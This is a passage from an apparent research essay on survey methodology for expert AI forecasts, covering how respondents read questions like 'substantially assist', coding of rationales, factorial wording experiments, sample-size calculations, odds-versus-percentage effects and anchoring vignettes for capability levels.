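| AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable | Probably satisfied, but five mathematicians have to judge |
| The Clay Institute has reported that a solution has been found | Arguable |
| The solution has met the conditions for the prize | Not satisfied before late 2028 at the earliest |

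The third reading is closest to FRI's wording and the hardest to judge. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement of a formally verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". It adds that getting from there to the required human understanding will be long and hard, and defends taking its time over evaluation. FRI could treat this as a report that a solution has been found, or that someone has announced one.

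An earlier case raises the same problem. In September 2026, OpenAI used up to 10,000 AI agents at once to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled", which is again slightly short of a plain statement. FRI needs the five mathematicians only if AI helped people, and here AI seems to have found the solution itself, though this is open to dispute. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge and another mathematician had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools that included OpenAI's. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen this work before it was released, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of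 its products had helped improve its models.

How FRI reads the question will greatly affect who looks accurate. LEAP uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Mayland's 2% for 2027 scores 0.0004 if the answer is no and 0.96 if it is yes. A forecast of 60% would score 0.36 for no and 0.16 for yes. If the Clay Institute plainly confirms either solution before the end of 2027, without waiting for the prize, FRI could resolve the question as yes, and Mayland would score badly even though he was right about the prize rules.

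### Coding the rationales

LEAP's published summary groups the rationales by forecast and describes what people in each group tended to write, without counts. This is a good way to discover readings but a poor way to measure them. A coder who knows that a vague rationale came with a forecast of 5% can easily see a strict reading in it. To measure readings, the researcher should sort by reading first and look at the forecasts last:

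1. Read a small batch of rationales to find the possible readings, then set that batch aside.
2. Fix the categories and write down an example of each. "Assist" and "solve" need separate codes, because someone can be strict about one and relaxed about the other.
3. Include the category "no reading stated" for both.
4. Delete the forecasts from the remaining rationales, including any numbers in the text that give them away.
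5. Have two people code every rationale without seeing each other's codes.
6. Calculate their agreement and settle the differences.
7. Only then compare the forecasts.

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance used for interview transcripts, also works with more than two categories. Suppose two coders read 200 rationales and record how each person understood "substantially assist":

| | Coder B: broad | Coder B: strict | Coder B: none stated | Total |
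|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: broad** | 24 | 2 | 10 | 36 |
| **Coder A: strict** | 2 | 28 | 6 | 36 |
| **Coder A: none stated** | 6 | 10 | 112 | 128 |
| **Total** | 32 | 40 | 128 | 200 |

They agree on 24 + 28 + 112 = 164 rationales, or 82%. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply each category's two totals, add the results and divide by 200²:

(36 × 32 + 36 × 40 + 128 × 128) / 40,000 ≈ 0.47.

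Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.66, which is decent but leaves room for improvement. The table shows that the coders disagreed only 4 times about whether a reading was broad or strict, but 32 times about whether the person had stated a reading at all. They need a rule for when a hint is clear enough to count, rather than better definitions of "broad" and "strict".

Once the codes are final, the researcher can compare the median forecast for each reading. A difference wouldn't prove that the reading caused it, because people who are optimistic about AI may also be more generous about what counts as assistance. For the prize rules, though, the three dates offer a way to tell the two apart. Let G(t) be the chance that someone finds a solution with enough help from AI by the end of year t. If recognition takes at least w years, the chance of recognition by then is at most

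G(t − w).

With the minimum wait of two years, a forecast for 2027 becomes a forecast about 2025, when the probability is close to zero. The wait has a much smaller effect on the 2040 forecast. The median expert's probability rises by 40 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, or about 4 points a year, so a two-year wait should lower the 2040 forecast by roughly 8 points. A seven-year wait would lower it by about 28 points, which is less than the 51-point spread of the middle half of the experts' forecasts for 2040.

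If people who mention the prize rules are far below the others for 2027 but only slightly below for 2040, their reading of the question probably explains the gap. If they are 40 points lower for 2040 as well, they must also disagree about something else, such as what AI will be able to do. This comparison is rough because the experts' median already mixes both readings, but FRI has the rationales and forecasts needed to make it.

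### People who don't state a reading

In the invented example, both coders found no stated reading of the question in 112 of the 200 rationales. The people who wrote these may not have used FRI's definition, even though they didn't object to it. A rationale explains why someone chose a number. As with silent misinterpretations in interviews, someone who assumed that any correct proof would count had no reason to mention it.

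Forecasters are also more likely to state some readings than others in their rationales. A forecaster who finds the two-year rule has a strong argument for a low number and will naturally write it down, while one who never looked at the rules can't mention them. The strict reading of "solve" may therefore be overrepresented among forecasters who state a reading, even if it is rare overall.

The prizes for good rationales may also distort the counts. In LEAP's first round, FRI offered ten prizes of $200. On a question about the weaknesses of AI, it told forecasters that they were likely to win by naming an important weakness that few others would think of. That is a sensible way to collect new ideas, but it discourages people from writing down obvious things, such as an ordinary reading of a question.

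The coder should therefore report stated readings as minimums. If 36 of 200 people clearly used the strict reading, then at least 18% did. Even if those 36 were half of the people who stated a reading, it would be wrong to drop the majority who stated none and report 50%. It would be better to find out how that majority read the question by sending a short written probe to a random sample of them, preferably within a day or two.

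### Explanations written after the number

Even a clear rationale may not describe how the forecaster reached the number. Verbal reports rely on traces in working memory, according to *Evaluating Survey Questions*. Few of those traces may be left by the time a forecaster has settled on 20%, checked a few articles and started writing a paragraph for a prize judge. The paragraph may instead give the best case for 20% that the forecaster could find afterwards.

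Mayland's account has this weakness too. By the time of the interview, he had analysed other forecasters' rationales and co-authored the LEAP report, so he knew which parts of the question had caused trouble. His explanation is believable because it fits his 2% forecast for 2027 very well. It is less clear whether he noticed the ambiguity of "substantially assist" while forecasting or only later.

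A survey could reduce the problem by saving a timestamp for each number and each sentence, so that the coder can separate remarks typed before the first number from those added afterwards. Earlier remarks are better evidence of what influenced the forecast, although some people will have had a number in mind before typing anything.

### Automated follow-up questions

Unlike a comment box, a chatbot can ask respondents what they meant. Hinck, King and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, automate cognitive debriefing, a detailed conversation with a respondent about a question they have just answered. They consider debriefing the best way to test whether people understand a question, but note that researchers rarely do it because it takes so long.

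Hinck and colleagues first set out formally what any survey question assumes about interpretation, chiefly that respondents understand the question as the researcher does. A specially tuned chatbot then debriefs far more people than human interviewers could, and researchers analyse the transcripts and summarise the different interpretations. They can then rewrite the question and test it again until respondents interpret it as intended. Hinck and colleagues tried this on some of the most common survey questions and found "large disconnects" between what researchers intended and what respondents understood.

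If widely used questions have this problem, an unusual question about every task or all occupations probably has it too. But the result can't be used to estimate how often AI researchers misread HLMI or FAOL. The method also needs an intended reading to compare respondents' readings with. There clearly is one for "feasibility, not adoption", but there may not be one for the seven parts of a milestone definition that surveys leave partly open, such as reliability. Where there isn't one, the chatbot can only show how much respondents differ from one another.

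Before relying on a chatbot for timeline surveys, a researcher should check that respondents really read the questions the way it reports. Planting known flaws in questions, as Blair and Conrad did, would work well. For example, the researcher could remove "feasibility, not adoption" from one version of FAOL and see whether the chatbot detects more people thinking about adoption. Human interviewers could also debrief a random subset of respondents to see whether the interviewers find the same readings as the chatbot, in similar proportions.

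The chatbot's questions can influence people too. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), which compares four kinds of chatbot probe, had participants rate the questions on scales such as "helpful", "repetitive" and "intrusive" and describe the chatbot's questioning style. The participants were frequent survey-takers, and busy AI researchers may have less patience. In a survey about AI, the quality of the chatbot's questions is also evidence of what AI can do, and it could change a researcher's next forecast, so the conversation should wait until they have answered every question about timelines.

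## Testing explanations with wording experiments

In 1940, American pollsters asked some people whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should "allow" them. In the first group, 46% wanted to forbid the speeches, but 62% of the second group would not allow them, even though forbidding something is the same as not allowing it. Donald Rugg reported the result in *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941). When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s, Americans had become more tolerant of such speeches, but the gap between the two wordings was still large.

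This is the classic split-ballot experiment. In its modern form, researchers randomly assign each person a wording, so the groups should hold the same opinions on average. With 1,000 people in each group, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 16 points has to come from the wording.

The method works even if people don't know why they answered as they did. Each person saw only one of the two verbs, so nobody could have told an interviewer that the other verb would have changed their mind. But the experiment didn't show why the verb mattered. In 1986, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz suggested that people without a strong view tend to say no to both questions, because forbidding and allowing both sound like taking a stand.

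### Too many differences at once

ESPAI already contains a split-ballot experiment, since respondents are randomly assigned either the HLMI question or the FAOL question. Unlike Rugg's experiment, it changes much more than one word. The two versions differ in the disruption clause, the questions about single occupations, the last date on the form, the name of the milestone, and the structure of the definition, which has two steps only in the FAOL version.

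Even the last date on the form could affect the answers. *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (Becker, Duersch and Eife, 2023) reports two large experiments, in the United States and Germany, in which people assigned probabilities to ranges of future inflation. When the researchers shifted, stretched or compressed the ranges, the forecasts changed in the same way. The ESPAI form offers three dates instead of a full set of ranges, but the inflation task is still closer to a timeline question than Schwarz's example of television viewing, and the results are a good reason to give every group the same dates.

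The 69-year gap combines the effects of all these differences. A factorial experiment, which varies several things independently in the same sample, can isolate those effects with far fewer people than experiments that change one thing at a time.

### A factorial experiment

The researcher starts with a plain version of the question that has no special name for the milestone:

> When will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? Ignore any advantage that comes only from being human. Think feasibility, not adoption.

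The survey software then flips five virtual coins for each respondent. Each coin decides one feature of the page, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible versions.

| Feature | Version A | Version B | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | "Every task" | "Every occupation" | "Task" read narrowly | Later dates for occupations with all else equal |
| Disruption clause | Present | Absent | Disruption clause | Later dates without it |
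| Preceding examples | None | Four occupations, then one of the last to be automated | Earlier questions | Later dates after the examples |
| Physical work | No mention | "Include physical as well as mental work" | Physical work only in occupations | Later dates for tasks, little change for occupations |
| Feasibility | Standard reminder | Stronger reminder beside the answer boxes | Adoption read into FAOL | Earlier dates for occupations, little change for tasks |

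To find the effect of the disruption clause, the researcher compares everyone who saw it with everyone who didn't. The other four features are equally common in both groups, so their effects cancel out. The researcher then uses the same respondents to compare people who saw the examples with people who didn't.

The wording used to test each feature has to change as little else as possible. For example, "Include physical as well as mental work" names no job, because a hard example could itself lead people to give later dates. The examples should also be the same whether the question is about tasks or occupations. People asked about "every task" would then estimate dates for truck drivers and surgeons too, even though this makes the page slightly odd.

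Half of the respondents could see a stronger reminder beside the answer boxes, such as "If machines could do the work but no employer used them, count it as done." The other half should see a sentence of similar length that has nothing to do with adoption, like "If you are unsure, please give your best estimate and continue," because any extra sentence there may make people more careful.

If physical work or feasibility explains why the dates for tasks and occupations differ, the wording change should affect the two dates by different amounts. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. If the stronger reminder instead brings both dates 15 years closer, people were thinking about adoption in both cases, so adoption can't explain why the dates differ.

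If the dates for tasks and occupations still differ, people may be reading "task" narrowly, or reluctance to imagine machines in charge may be delaying the date for occupations. To test the first explanation, a sixth coin flip could decide whether each page about tasks includes the sentence "A whole job counts as a task." If people read the word narrowly without this sentence, adding it should make their dates later.

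Two extra groups should get the original HLMI and FAOL pages, because the published gap dates from 2023 and may have grown or shrunk since. These groups also show whether the plain version has lost something important. If the original pages still produce a large gap but the plain ones don't, the cause may be the name "full automation of labor" or the two-step definition.

The analysis works best on the logarithm of the number of years, because wording probably stretches a short wait by fewer years than a long one. On this scale, effects that multiply the wait become effects that add up. Between the raw medians of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, the gap is

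ln 70 − ln 20 ≈ 1.25.

Suppose the experiment attributes 0.50 of this to the word "occupation", 0.45 to the examples and 0.10 to the missing disruption clause, which leaves 0.20 for everything else. In years, these invented results mean

20 × 1.65 × 1.57 × 1.11 × 1.22 ≈ 70.

In this case, the examples would lengthen a wait by 57%, adding 11 years to a wait of 20 years and 29 to a wait of 50. Describing the effect as a fixed number of years would therefore be misleading.

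### How many people it takes

The sample size depends on how much people disagree when they answer the same question. Adamczewski's percentiles give a rough answer. The middle 70% of waits ran from 7 to 50 years for HLMI and from 20 to 200 for FAOL. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, this range covers 2.07 standard deviations (σ), so

σ for HLMI = (ln 50 − ln 7) / 2.07 ≈ 0.95

σ for FAOL = (ln 200 − ln 20) / 2.07 ≈ 1.11.

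Both are near 1, and the average of their squares is about 1.07.

Next, the researcher chooses the smallest effect worth finding. A feature that explains a quarter of the gap has an effect δ of 1.25 / 4 ≈ 0.313, which turns a wait of 20 years into 27. For an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 2 × 7.85 × 1.07 / 0.098 ≈ 170.

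The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so detecting a feature that explains a tenth of the gap takes about 1,070 people per group, while detecting one that explains half takes 43.

In the factorial experiment, 340 people are enough to test all five features at this level, with 170 on each side of every comparison. Only about 11 people see each of the 32 versions, but this doesn't matter because the experiment doesn't need to compare single versions. Testing the features one at a time, with a shared control group, would take six groups of 170, or 1,020 people.

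Even if no feature matters, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five tests will look significant. A simple remedy is to use a 1% threshold for each test, which raises the total sample needed to about 510.

Interactions take many more people to detect. To find out whether the reminder affects occupations more than tasks, the researcher has to compare two effects, each estimated from half the sample. Detecting a difference of 0.313 between them takes about 1,370 people in total, four times as many as detecting a simple effect of the same size. Detecting a difference half as large takes about 5,500.

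The adoption and physical-work explanations both predict interactions, so a sample of 340 can't test them properly. A smaller first step is to test whether mentioning physical work makes dates later among people asked about tasks. This requires 340 people in the tasks half of the sample, so 680 overall. It can't show that dates for occupations are unaffected, but if the dates for tasks don't get later, that would be evidence against the physical-work explanation.

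A survey the size of ESPAI could run the full experiment. According to AI Impacts, the 2023 round went to around 20,000 researchers and 15% responded. At that rate, getting 1,370 respondents would require about 9,100 invitations. Paying each respondent $50, as AI Impacts has done, would cost just under $70,000.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that everyone names dates and that researchers disagree about as much as they did in 2023. A pilot with 50 people would help check the second assumption. If σ has risen to 1.3, each group needs 270 people instead of 170.

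### "Never", "already" and distant dates

Some people answer "never", which Grace and colleagues enter as 100 million years. This number distorts the average even on a logarithmic scale, because its natural logarithm is 18.4, compared with 4.2 for 70 years. In a group of 170, a single "never" raises the average logarithm by 0.08, so four would create an effect as large as the one the experiment is designed to detect.

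Leaving out people who answer "never" isn't a good solution, because the wording may influence who gives that answer. If 10% say "never" for occupations and 2% for tasks, deleting them removes many more pessimists from the occupations group than from the tasks group. The two groups are then no longer comparable, which was the main benefit of random assignment.

One solution is to treat every answer above 1,000 years as 1,000. A "never" then raises the group's average by less than 0.02. The limit is arbitrary, so the researcher should choose it before seeing the data and check that limits of 500 and 10,000 lead to the same conclusion. Another solution is to compare the ranks of the answers, with "never" ranked last. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, a standard rank test needs about 5% more people than a comparison of averages, and a comparison of medians needs 57% more. Grace and colleagues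 compared the 2022 and 2023 dates using a third method, Yuen's test, which trims the extremes from both groups.

The share of people who answer "never" is also a useful result. If the stronger reminder about feasibility makes "never" much rarer, some people presumably meant that society would never let it happen.

At the other extreme, someone may answer zero years because they think machines can already do every task. Zero has no logarithm, so the researcher could enter half a year instead. If many people answer this way, comparing ranks is safer than comparing averages, because the average would change if the researcher entered a month instead of half a year.

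Very distant dates make a shift in forecasts harder to detect, even when nobody answers "never". In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 248 AI researchers predicted which year other AI researchers would name in a forecast. Half of their answers fell between 2034 and 2060, and the median was about 2050. But the mean was 2074, and the standard deviation was 161 years. With that much spread, an experiment that analyzed the untransformed number of years would need about 4,050 people per group to detect a ten-year shift.

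### Asking the same person both questions

The designs so far ask each person one version. The alternative is to ask everyone about both HLMI and FAOL, in random order.

Asking each person about both milestones requires fewer people than asking separate groups, because each person serves as their own comparison. An optimist will tend to give early dates for both milestones, so their optimism largely cancels out. If the correlation between people's two answers is 0.6, about 70 people are enough to detect an effect of 0.313, compared with 340 in separate groups.

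Asking the same people both questions also reveals inconsistencies that comparing separate groups can't. If 60 out of 100 people put FAOL decades after HLMI, the gap exists within those people's own beliefs, or at least in how they read the two questions.

But people who notice the similarity may adjust their second answer to fit the first. Random order makes this visible, as in these invented median waits:

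| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI first | HLMI: 20 years | FAOL: 28 years |
| FAOL first | FAOL: 70 years | HLMI: 50 years |

In the first answers, FAOL takes 3.5 times as long as HLMI, which reproduces the original gap. Within each group, where people saw both questions, FAOL takes only 1.4 times as long. On the logarithmic scale, the gap shrinks from 1.25 to 0.34, a drop of almost three quarters. A researcher who looked only at the differences within people would conclude that the wording hardly matters.

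The survey could also show people both answers after the second question and let them change either one. If most of those who began with HLMI raise their HLMI estimate from 20 years towards 70, they probably hadn't considered the hard jobs until the second question. If those who began with FAOL instead lower their FAOL estimate from 70 years, the FAOL wording may have misled them. People who still keep a wide gap are the most likely to think HLMI and FAOL are different events, and the survey should ask them how the two differ.

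Estimates of how much the wording affected the published dates should use only the first answers, because ESPAI respondents never had the chance to revise theirs.

### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect in this field comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Superforecasters gave 1% and 0.38%, and experts gave 6% and 3%.

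In a follow-up survey, FRI asked people from the same sample to give probabilities as "1 in X" instead of as percentages. Before answering, they saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

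A few weeks of news can't explain a change like that. But the follow-up changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so, as with HLMI and FAOL, it's unclear which difference in wording mattered. Perhaps people who consider something "very unlikely" write 5% when they are thinking of numbers from 0 to 100, and one in several million when they have just read about lightning. Or examples of rare events might lower the estimates even if people answer in percentages.

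A small factorial experiment could separate the effect of asking for odds from the effect of the examples. Half the respondents would answer in percentages and half in odds. Within each half, some would see no examples, some would see rare events and some would see ordinary ones, such as a die landing on five. For people answering in percentages, the lightning example would appear as 0.0003%. If those who saw it also gave tiny numbers, the examples would be responsible.

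AI Impacts doubts that the result undermines its own surveys, in which the median researcher put the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 5% or 10%. Lead researcher Katja Grace argues that someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and if 5% means almost nothing, it is unclear what 10% or 50% would mean. Grace adds that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that even if it is real, the odds may not be more reliable than the percentages.

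Her last argument is the most useful because it uses data on experts. Researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than other researchers. They have probably met comparisons with rare events, so their numbers should have been lower if a few such comparisons were enough to make people abandon their 5%. However, people who are worried about AI are more likely to think about it in the first place, which could hide a drop.

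Some evidence also suggests that experts don't feel confined to whole percentages. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2030 if progress was slow. Because experts do use very small numbers when they think a risk is very small, a 750,000-fold effect on their answers is hard to believe, but a much smaller one would still matter. If odds and examples lowered their answers by a factor of only 750, 5% would become 1 in 15,000. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers would show how large the effect is for them.

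In timeline surveys, the answer format can distort small probabilities the most. The median researcher gave FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years, and someone who writes 2% might easily write "1 in 1,000" on a form that asks for odds. The format can't move a 50% date very far, because people can express an even chance equally well in percentages or odds.

### The framing tests promised for LEAP

LEAP could run such experiments on experts every month. In November 2025, a researcher who co-wrote its first report said that the panel was including tests of framing and of how it collects answers, and that FRI would share more about them later. The comment was posted in a discussion under Yarrow's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), which criticises a question about three scenarios for AI in 2030.

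Yarrow argues that even the "slow progress" scenario describes very capable AI, and that offering it as the lowest option could push people towards expecting fast progress. A defender of the survey replied that the experts didn't seem to think the slow scenario required much progress, since they gave it only 28%. Yarrow answered that if they had given it 95%, the defender could have said that the framing hadn't fooled them. Since either result could be used to defend the framing, neither shows that it was harmless. Yarrow compares the defender's reasoning to judging a drug from a trial without a control group. Yarrow is right, but this doesn't show that the scenarios biased the answers. To find out, FRI would have to give a random half of the panel an extra scenario in which AI barely improves.

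FRI's reports on the two waves from spring 2026, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), contain no results from the framing tests. In the second, FRI asks about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines by performance in "every primarily non-physical occupation". This definition would be worth testing. FRI could remove the restriction to non-physical work for half the panel and measure how much later that half's dates are.

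The panel may be slightly too small to split into two groups. Of the experts and superforecasters in that wave, 264 had also taken part in the first. If answers vary as much as in ESPAI, comparing two groups of 132 could reliably detect a wording that lengthened predicted waits by about 43%.

LEAP can ask the same people again months later, after they have forgotten the exact wording. Half the panel could get version A in March and version B in June, and the other half could get B first. Suppose B lengthens the predicted waits by w on the logarithmic scale, and news between March and June changes them by v. The first half's answers then change by v + w and the second half's by v − w. Subtracting the second change from the first removes v, and halving the result gives w. People also have less opportunity to make their two answers consistent than if they saw both versions on the same day.

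### Finding out what the words changed

Even a perfect experiment on the stronger reminder shows only that an extra sentence changed the dates. The sentence may have corrected people who were thinking about adoption, or it may have made respondents more optimistic by suggesting that the technology is nearly ready.

Asking people how they read the question, after they have given their dates, helps to tell these apart. Germany's central bank combined the two methods in a survey of German households, varying the wording of questions about inflation and then asking people what had come to mind, offering options such as the price of food and petrol or Germany's official inflation rate. For the feasibility experiment, the follow-up can be the closed written probe that separates feasibility from adoption.

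If the reminder leads fewer respondents to read the question as being about adoption, and the dates get earlier, that supports the adoption explanation. If fewer respondents read it that way and the dates stay the same, the misreading exists but has little effect on the dates. If the dates change but the readings don't, the reminder must be affecting the dates in some other way.

If adding a clarifying sentence to a question changes nothing, people may have understood the question all along, or they may have skipped the sentence. ESPAI randomly gives each researcher one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment, and one of these covers only the next 100 years. The medians were much the same in 2023, which AI Impacts considers a sign that the finding is robust. That may be true if researchers think nearly all the risk falls within that period. But researchers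 who overlooked the time limit would also give similar answers, and a follow-up question asking which period they had in mind would show how many did.

With both kinds of data, the researcher can estimate how much a misreading matters. Suppose 40% of people asked about occupations normally think of adoption, and the stronger reminder reduces this to 15%. Their average wait falls by 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. If the reminder works only by changing how people read the question, the adoption reading must lengthen a person's wait by

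0.15 / (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.60,

which is a factor of about 1.8. Since 40% of people have this reading under the normal wording, it raises the average by 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, or about a fifth of the 1.25 gap.

Because the survey randomly assigns who sees the reminder, this calculation isn't distorted if pessimists are more inclined to think about adoption, as a simple comparison between people who read the question differently would be.

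This estimate assumes that the reminder affects dates only through the adoption reading, and that people report their reading accurately. The second assumption is doubtful if the reminder is still fresh in their minds, since they may choose "when machines could do the work" because the survey has just told them to. If 10% of the people who saw the reminder did this, only 15 of the 25 percentage points would be a real change in reading. The adoption reading would then lengthen waits by a factor of 2.7 instead of 1.8. Interviewing a few people from both groups would help show how often this happens.

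## Finding out which capability level a respondent has in mind

An expert who gives a date for "high-level machine intelligence" has some kind of machine in mind, if only vaguely. To find out which kind, a researcher can describe several increasingly capable AI systems and ask the expert which of them would meet the milestone and when each will exist. A wording experiment can show that a phrase affects the dates experts give, but not which machine they are picturing.

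Three descriptions are enough to show how this works:

- **System A** can do any piece of work that a skilled professional does on a computer in a day. About one piece in five goes wrong, so a person has to check everything.
- **System B** can do all that System A can. It can also hold any desk job for a year, with no more mistakes and no more supervision than a good employee.
- **System C** can do all that System B can. It can also run robots that do any manual job, from plumbing to nursing, as well as an experienced worker.

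All three systems cost less than the people they could replace. Each system can do everything the one before it can, so it would be inconsistent for a respondent to expect C to arrive before B.

The expert first answers the ordinary HLMI question on a page they can't return to. The next page shows the three systems in random order, and the expert says whether each would count as HLMI. The last page lists the systems from A to C, and the expert gives the year by which each is 50% likely to exist.

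### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers call such descriptions anchoring vignettes. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) developed them for questions whose answers depend on where people draw the line between "some" and "a lot". One question was how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. Respondents answered for themselves and then for invented people who lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is about to win. Moses can't vote and feels that nobody in government cares. If one respondent says that Moses has "some say" and another that he has "no say at all", they are using the scale differently, because Moses's situation is the same for both.

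According to *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, people's answers about themselves ranked China and Mexico in the wrong order, and the vignettes corrected this. Eyesight is a better test because an eye chart measures it independently. The chart showed that Slovakians saw substantially better than Chinese respondents, but people's ratings of their own sight showed the opposite. After the vignette correction, the ratings agreed with the chart.

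In a timeline survey, the vague term is the name of the milestone, and the AI systems replace Alison and Moses. The method assumes vignette equivalence, which means that everyone understands a description in the same way, apart from random error. It also assumes response consistency, which means that each person applies one standard throughout, so an expert uses the same standard to estimate when HLMI will arrive as to judge the three systems.

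*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions on people over 50 in eight African and Asian countries, and neither held in comparisons between countries. AI researchers have more in common than those respondents, but they can still interpret the same description very differently. In the dispute over LEAP's "slow progress" scenario, Yarrow thought it described something close to AGI, while the survey's defender thought most of it was close to what AI could already do in 2025.

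A pretest can catch the worst descriptions. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, asked 201 people to put pictures of health problems in order of severity. They kept the versions that most people (about 80% to 97%) ranked as intended. AI researchers could test descriptions of the three systems the same way, provided the pretest leaves out the phrase "can do all that System A can", which reveals the order.

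Response consistency needs a different check. Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues, in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, had people describe and rate their own health, then in a later interview showed them vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. A person who uses the same standard both times should give the same rating. A timeline survey could ask experts to describe the least capable system that would count as HLMI, then include each expert's own description, unlabelled, in a follow-up survey some months later. Experts who then say the system doesn't count as HLMI have changed their standard.

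### Level and pace

The date someone gives for the milestone, their headline date, is the date they expect for the level they have in mind. If Dᵢ(L) is the date by which person i expects level L, and Lᵢ is the level that person requires, then

headline dateᵢ = Dᵢ(Lᵢ).

Two people who both say 2040 may therefore be talking about different machines. In this invented example, four researchers answer in 2030:

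| | Years until A | Years until B | Years until C | Lowest system that counts | Headline date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 5 | 10 | 20 | B | 2040 |
| David | 10 | 20 | 40 | A | 2040 |
| Emeka | 10 | 20 | 40 | C | 2070 |
| Fumiko | 20 | 40 | 80 | B | 2070 |

Headline dates alone don't show which respondents agree. Carla and David give the same date, but David expects every system to take twice as long as Carla does. David and Emeka expect exactly the same future, and their dates differ by 30 years only because they have different capability levels in mind. Carla and Fumiko are also 30 years apart, but they have the same capability level in mind and disagree about the pace of progress.

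To split the spread, the analyst chooses one system as a reference, here System B. Let p be the logarithm of a person's wait for B, which measures the pace they expect. Let l be the amount that has to be added to p to get the logarithm of their headline wait, which measures how far their level is from B. With logarithms to base 2, every doubling of the wait adds 1. For the four people in order, p is 3.32, 4.32, 4.32 and 5.32, and l is 0, −1, 1 and 0. The variance of the headline waits then splits as

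Var(p + l) = Var(p) + Var(l) + 2 Cov(p, l)

1 = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.

Half of the spread comes from pace and half from levels. The covariance is zero because the researchers who expect slow progress don't set a higher bar than the others. If Carla required only System A, David and Emeka required System B, and Fumiko required System C, the total variance would be 2. Pace and levels would still contribute 0.5 each, and the remaining 1 would come from researchers who expect slow progress also setting a higher bar. No calculation can assign that part to pace or to levels, so the analyst should report it separately.

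The logarithms are important because, in plain years, the result can depend heavily on which system is the reference. An analyst who used plain years and divided the overlap equally would attribute 25% of the spread in the table to pace with A as the reference, 50% with B and 100% with C. With logarithms the share is 50% in all three cases, because everyone in the example expects each step to double the wait. Real experts will disagree about how much each step adds. Some will expect AI to automate desk work quickly but take far longer with robotics, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with each system as the reference and report the range.

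Carelessness also affects the split. If Carla types 20 years for System B when she means 10, her p goes up by 1 and her l goes down by 1. Random errors in the reference date therefore make both parts look larger and create a negative covariance between p and l. Asking some respondents again a few weeks later would show how large these errors are.

LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between people. Graded descriptions would separate that disagreement into disagreement about AI and disagreement about what words mean.

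### Applying the split to tasks and occupations

The same three systems could help explain why respondents expect FAOL so much later than HLMI. Half of the respondents would see the original HLMI page and half the original FAOL page. Both groups would then judge the systems and estimate when each will exist.

If the HLMI group mostly accepts System B, the FAOL group accepts only System C, and both groups give similar dates for each system, then respondents take the two names to mean different capability levels. Either the narrow reading of "task" or the physical-work reading would produce this result. To distinguish between these readings, the researcher could add a system that does any manual task with clear instructions but can't hold a whole job.

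The two groups may instead set the same bar, with the FAOL group giving later dates for every system. That would suggest that the earlier questions on the FAOL page caused the difference. If the groups agree on the bar and on the date for each system, but their headline dates are still decades apart, people can't have worked out their headline dates from the definitions.

### The level that the dates imply

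An expert may decide on a capability level only when the survey asks for one, just as an expert in an interview may invent a definition on request. The dates partly avoid this problem, because we can infer a level from them without asking the expert to state it. David's headline date matches his date for System A, so he was probably thinking of something like System A, even if he later says otherwise.

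With three systems, a headline date can fall in seven places: before A, at A, between A and B, at B, between B and C, at C, or after C. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* uses the same arithmetic to turn answers on a five-point scale into positions on a seven-point one. If David says that only System C counts, but his headline date matches System A, he either raised his standard when he saw the descriptions or didn't apply it when he gave the date. The implied level (A) then better explains his original date, while the stated level (C) better predicts what he would say on reflection.

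If a respondent expects A, B and C all to arrive in the same year, their dates don't show which of the three they had in mind. This makes little difference to their forecast, because they would give the same date for any of them.

### A day's work and AGI on one panel

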